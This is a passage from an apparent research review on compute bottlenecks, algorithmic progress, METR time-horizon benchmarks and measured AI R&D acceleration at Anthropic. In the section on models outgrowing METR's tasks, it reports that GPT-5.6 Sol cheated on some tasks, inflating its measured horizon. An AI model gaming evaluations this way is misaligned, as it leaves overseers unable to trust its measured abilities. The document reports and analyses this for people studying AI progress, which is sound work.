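The formula also has a problem that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions. It treats the two inputs alike, so a low ρ limits what extra chips can do without extra researchers as much as it limits what extra researchers can do without extra chips. Figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues show that the computing power used for training has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Staff at leading companies have recently grown two to three times a year. At ρ = −0.4, researchers should by now be the scarce input, and more chips should hardly help. Companies would be spending a shrinking share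 of their budgets on chips, but they keep asking for more chips. This is strong evidence against a low ρ if K means raw computing power, but much weaker evidence if K means the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number has grown far less.

Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. He expects limited computing power to matter little while research labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, and a great deal from about 100,000 times. He seems to underestimate its effect in the lower range. With 1,000 times the labour, progress runs at 32 times today's pace if ρ, which measures how easily labour can substitute for computing power, is 0, but only 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

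### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies themselves. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Their method assumes that companies keep costs down. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, such a company buys more computing power per researcher, and the size of this response shows how easily it can swap one for the other. If H is the number of staff, w the wage and c the price of a unit of compute, then

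ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/c) + constant

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is above 1, the two are substitutes, and limited computing power puts no ceiling on what more researchers can achieve. If it is below 1, they are complements, and an intelligence explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next so much easier that progress would accelerate even with a fixed human workforce. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

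The first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, was 2.58. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and would make research labour an excellent replacement for compute. The second version replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run, measured as research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

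Both answers come from the same shift in spending. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling steeply relative to wages. Companies were therefore spending a larger share on the input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace researchers. The second version uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs were growing so fast. By that measure, companies were spending a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

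Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The first has better data. But if it described AI research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The second depends heavily on an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the study could not detect whether companies ran fewer of them as they became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Their staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

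They repeated the analysis in several ways, for instance by leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind, whose wage data are the best. In every repeat, the second version gave an elasticity close to or below zero. They describe the first version's results as qualitatively similar too, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That is below the threshold of 1, but too close to distinguish from it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace.

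Newer work has done little to narrow this down. In a September 2026 review, Cunningham and colleagues cite only Whitfill and Wu's estimate for this parameter and call it inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on a compute bottleneck mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model published in October, leaves experiment compute to future research.

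Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much each team achieves. Using AI systems as the labour would make this cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also propose randomised compute budgets, and tests of how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. They note that very few organisations could test an idea at the largest scale, because doing so takes enough chips to train a leading model.

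### What companies spend on experiments and staff

The ceilings of 32 and 6 rest on the assumption that compute and labour have equal weight in today's progress. Company accounts allow a rough check of this. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three companies, though for Anthropic it could not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
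|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2,900 million, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other costs | included above | $86 million | $48 million |

Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research and training compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The rest of OpenAI's spending would have paid for nine more sets of final runs, or about 900 tests each costing 1% as much as a full set. The margins of error are wide, and MiniMax's figure drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of computation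 is probably smaller than their share of spending.

If a company buys inputs in competitive markets and chooses the cheapest mix, an input's share of its research spending shows how much research output rises when the company uses more of that input. For example, if compute is 75% of spending, 1% more compute raises output by 0.75%. Counting only staff and research compute, compute's share is 75% at MiniMax, 72% at Z.ai and at least 59% at Anthropic. Ho and Whitfill use a range of 59 to 75%, with two-thirds as their central value. The Gemini researcher's guess of a fivefold gain from ten times the compute falls within that range, since it implies that 1% more compute raises output by about 0.7%.

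If α is two-thirds instead of one half, the ceiling becomes 1.5<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. It falls from 32 to about 8 at ρ = −0.2, and from about 6 to less than 3 at ρ = −0.4. Davidson's judgement that the ceiling is probably above 30 would then require ρ to be above about −0.12. So a good part of the disagreement about the ceiling could come from different choices of weights, which get much less attention than ρ.

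The weights matter even without a ceiling. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if labour has a weight of one-third, 1,000 times as much labour makes progress only ten times faster. The returns to software research, r, also shrink by a factor of three once compute stops growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this takes all their estimates of r below 1, so software progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden allowed far less for the same problem, using their judgement to lower r from 4 to 3. Dividing by three instead would have given about 1.3, and their later deductions would have taken it well below 1.

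This seems a more serious objection to a software intelligence explosion than the argument from factories, because it doesn't require ρ to be negative. But it has weaknesses. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so prices may not reflect what the chips contribute, and the current mix of spending depends on good researchers being scarce and expensive. Ho and Whitfill's count of research inputs at AI companies also leaves out academic work, which probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

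More recent figures show that companies are still buying computing power very quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show whether experiments are getting a larger or smaller share of research budgets.

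### Gains that appear only at large scale

Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends partly on the kind of algorithms researchers are looking for. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the training run, and much of past progress may have depended on changes whose benefits grow this way.

An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements one at a time with older methods, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, including the transformer design itself, they made the model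 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM. Multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained the different designs at a range of sizes. The newer refinements to the transformer saved about the same proportion of computing power at every size, while the switch from the LSTM to the transformer saved more at larger sizes. They extrapolated that this switch cut the computing power needed for the training runs of 2023 by a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, which also matters more in larger runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360. Measured in doublings, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. For a training run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the decade of better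 algorithms might have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of only 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

They also show that a company can appear to keep improving its algorithms without inventing anything. If it trains the same kind of transformer on more and more compute, its algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. This improvement would stop if the company stopped adding compute.

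The factor of 352 is extrapolated a long way from small models. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and better data or inventions that the study left out might explain the gap. The study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain even if the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's trends is 25% larger or smaller than estimated. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a University of Chicago team, reaches a similar view from a literature survey and some small tests. It reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances.

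Automated researchers with a fixed cluster would struggle to recognise such algorithms in small tests and would benefit little from them without more chips. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), research fellow James Tillman discusses what this means for AI researchers with small experiment budgets.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the finding could support either side. The case for slower progress uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew. With training runs held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that smaller gain still comes from the switch to the transformer. Forecasters who project the faster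 rate into a period with fixed chips may therefore be starting from a rate about twice as high as it should be.

The case for faster progress is that larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, so discoveries people made with smaller runs may be a poor guide to what AI systems would find later. If companies were already doing training runs of 10<sup>32</sup> operations when they automated research, the AI researchers might discover many methods that are useless at today's scale. This would make an explosion more likely the later automation comes, which fits Kokotajlo's doubt about whether early automation goes with faster progress. But unlike the case for slower progress, which relies on algorithms that researchers have measured, this argument relies on algorithms that nobody has found yet. Forethought also notes that the evidence covers only the main stage of training. It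 suspects that training models to reason depends on scale too, but knows of no study that measures by how much.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips, so automating research cannot help. They think the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found may have another explanation, which is that researchers discovered algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger clusters. AI researchers with a fixed cluster would have good reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. There is little evidence on how much they would find, because the companies with the most researchers have had the least need to look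 for such methods.

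## Trials and benchmarks of AI doing research work

Testers outside the AI companies give current models pieces of research work and compare the results with what people produce, to find out how close AI is to doing all of AI research. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI agents, which are models that work through a task step by step using tools such as a code editor. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs.

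### How METR measures time horizons

METR first needs the human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the agent's chance of success is

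p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>]

At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% where (t/h)<sup>β</sup> is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is ½. With β at ½, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of only half an hour. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

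A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

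The people whose times set the task lengths are new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that person's work. The tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole. The horizon therefore overstates how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

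### Models have outgrown the tasks

METR originally found that horizons doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 update used a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 109 on the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the latest results in November, using some much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The choice of rate greatly affects any extension of the trend, because horizons grow about threefold a year if they double every seven months, tenfold if they double every 3.6 months, and 17-fold if they double every 89 days.

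| Model | METR's result published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the earlier task set has too few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When an agent succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% depends on a few results. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

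In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too conservative because of Opus 4.6, though she didn't take its 12-hour figure literally. The November result of about a working week is near the top of her January range.

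GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks, which made its time horizon hard to measure. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but the times people need for them are less certain. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are estimates. If people would need only half as long as METR assumes, the horizons are twice as long as they should be. An error of the same proportion on every task would leave the doubling time unchanged. But if METR overestimates the times for long tasks by a larger proportion than those for short ones, horizons will seem to grow faster than they do.

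### Trials with human developers

A model that can do a task alone may still be little help to someone who knows the work well. METR tested this with a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers on major open-source projects picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, splitting up large projects so that each task would take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to METR's February 2026 account, developers took about 20% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that they nevertheless believed AI was making them faster. The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust people's reports of how much AI helps them.

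METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save a lot of time. Some ran several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to define. The raw data show a speedup of 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up, probably by more than these figures, and that this kind of trial no longer gives reliable results.

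A reanalysis of the same data supports METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers also tended to withhold these tasks, the average would be too low. Even so, the estimate for the developer who benefited most was only 25%. The typical speedup could be several-fold only if the unmeasured tasks were very different from the measured ones.

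Methods that are easier to run than trials give much larger estimates of the speedup. For a February 2026 note, a METR researcher had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026 and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound on the true benefit, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and might never have done some of them by hand. In METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times faster, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

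In a November 2026 pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means training an already trained model further. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

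This is a much cleaner comparison than a survey, and it concerns a real part of AI research. A faster training program lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so the task is a small example of the savings that Davidson expects to raise the ceiling on progress. But it is one task with an obvious measure of success, and people still directed the work. The comparison is between two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Repeating it with each new model would at least show how quickly the benefit is growing.

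### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could take over some of its staff's tasks, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Many of these tasks require the model to find the relevant background itself. Epoch AI scores the work against a list of requirements that it would apply to an employee's work on the same task. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could leave the task to AI.

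In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Staff graded the work by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is a problem for forecasts that use the index to track progress towards automated research, since models with nearly the same score can differ so much on actual work.

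Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score in the October round, at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model closed about half of the remaining gap within a month. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading a score as the share of the job that AI can do, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or requested changes to every October result if a person had submitted it. Epoch AI had already dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

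The errors were often ones of judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and capped their output at too short a length, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when a competent researcher would have suspected the set-up. In November, models doing research tasks recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

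The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This could be a serious weakness in a large automated workforce. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and get thousands of proposals, but if the model can't recognise the best one, the company gains little and more copies would use more chip time on poor experiments.

### Choosing problems and judging results

Time horizons are mostly relevant to the Automated Coder milestone, which covers only coding. Full automation also requires research taste, and METR has begun to test some of it. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI that its researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. But models are improving at this kind of task. METR rated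 Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR doesn't yet have enough tasks of this kind to fit a trend like the one it fits for coding.

An earlier evaluation by METR, in June 2026, found the same weakness in Claude Mythos 5. The evaluation used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

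Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the usual time-horizon estimates greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Those figures correspond to tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, at 80% reliability. Estimates for the same models based on METR's measurements are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

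Part of that difference is expected, because METR chooses tidy tasks and times people who are new to them. Naam also infers the METR figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds another source of error. The difference in growth rates is harder to explain. From June to October 2026, the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Forecasters would find it harder to correct for an overestimate that grows over time than for one that stays at a factor of 30.

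In most of these tests, the model doesn't choose the problem. In Epoch AI's research-planning task, which comes closer to testing whether a model can decide what is worth studying, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. Even a good plan is hard to grade, because it may take months of work to find out whether the question was worth asking.

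The trials and benchmarks also leave out large experiments. Leading researchers have to choose which of the many ideas that worked on a few chips to test on thousands, and a wrong choice can waste weeks of a cluster's time. Testing whether a model can make that choice well would require running the large experiments, including some the model rejected, and few outside testers have enough chips.

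## Measurements from inside AI companies

The leading AI companies constantly run large experiments, and their records could show directly whether AI is speeding up research. Most of these records are confidential, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how they use AI in their research.

These figures measure two different things. The labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI. The pace multiplier is how many times faster overall AI progress is than its historical rate. The pace multiplier is smaller because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. Researchers at a company could therefore work ten times faster while its models improve only twice as fast.

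### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could refuse individual data requests but had no control over METR's methods or conclusions. METR neither asked for nor got access to Anthropic's unreleased models, so it relied on the company's test results.

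In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

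The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices use item response theory, a statistical method that can compare pupils who sat different exams. A model scores highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if only strong models do well on it, so not every model has to take every test. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of explanatory notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it:

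pace multiplier = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

Placing the break in the trend at October 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the progress Anthropic made in a single year would have taken roughly two.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A larger problem is that points on such an index have no natural size. The harder the hardest benchmarks are assumed to be, the larger recent gains appear. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the multiplier ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public benchmark data are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration.

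When METR included models from all developers, the multiplier fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived, as in the two years before. In a comment on METR's report in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. OpenAI's rate had doubled in 2024, when coding agents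 were still too weak to help much. A later start at Anthropic would also help explain the 1.4, because including OpenAI's models makes the earlier trend steeper.

METR accepts part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could explain the data from public models alone. The unreleased models, which METR dated by when most employees got access, make a lasting change more likely. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. But OpenAI's models also kept improving at the faster rate after 2024, so we can't tell from a lasting change whether AI caused it.

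METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. In interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code, and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

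Most of the evidence behind the 80% is secret. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what was in it. METR's guess still deserves more weight than a company's own claim, especially since Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. But outsiders can't check whether the secret evidence rules out the explanation based on reasoning training.

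METR also found no shortage of computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this part of why the assessment matters. But Anthropic keeps buying chips, so we can infer little from the finding about what would happen if the company had to work with the chips it already has. People still do the most important work. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might.

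Anthropic's public statements suggested less acceleration than its internal estimates. Its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had already passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful for a quantity this uncertain, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling.

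### The companies' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company allocates its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI leads the work, doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

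Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model judged how automated they were.

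So an AI system was judging how much of the work AI does, largely from written records, which may miss things like a decision two researchers reach over lunch. The index also measures AI's share of the work rather than its share of the work's value, and the least automated tasks may matter most.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone allow a wide range of dates. If the share of research that Claude leads grew in a straight line, it would reach 100% around February 2028. If it followed an S-shaped logistic curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it would pass 90% in February 2027. Neither projection implies full automation, because people still supervise the work that Claude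 leads.

Anthropic also published how it divided its computing power between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July 2026. It warned that the split doesn't show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research needs less computing power than training leading models. Data from a single week can't show how much the computing power for experiments grew during the year, and that growth matters a great deal for explaining the speed-up.

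OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding grew 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. Leading companies have also been adding computing power faster than staff, so the compute that agents use per researcher probably grew even more than 100-fold. But agent use is an input to research, and 100 times as much of it could produce far less than 100 times as much progress.

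Some of Anthropic's other figures come closer to measuring results. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up code that trains a model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This shows rapid progress at optimising code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times cheaper, since its engineers have presumably already made the easy improvements to the code for those runs. Anthropic published these unaudited figures days after filing to go public.

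Anthropic's staff surveys are weaker evidence, because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. In March 2026, the median employee reported getting four times as much done with AI. In October, in informal Slack polls where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was about 12 times for the most capable internal model. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

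In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt takes the fourfold figure to mean that Anthropic would value its AI as much as having staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely. Someone who finishes a coding task four times faster may forget how much of the week went on other work.

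### From more code to a labour uplift

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how large the gain could be, though Kwa's colleagues partly disagree.

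Suppose that researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that research depends on code and other work through a Cobb-Douglas production function. If code output has risen by a factor M and other work hasn't changed, the labour uplift U is

U = M<sup>β</sup>

If a researcher used to spend half their time coding, producing eight times as much code multiplies their overall output by 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8. The gain is much less than eightfold because the researcher still has to decide what to test, read the results and talk to colleagues.

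The Cobb-Douglas function assumes a specific degree to which coding can replace other research work, and this assumption might be wrong. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with other values for that degree, which is called the elasticity of substitution.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied speed-up of coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
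| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for code output to rise eightfold, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code can easily replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise. The two effects almost cancel out when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eight.

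The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. AI may also speed up work on simple code more than work on the code that matters most. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7.

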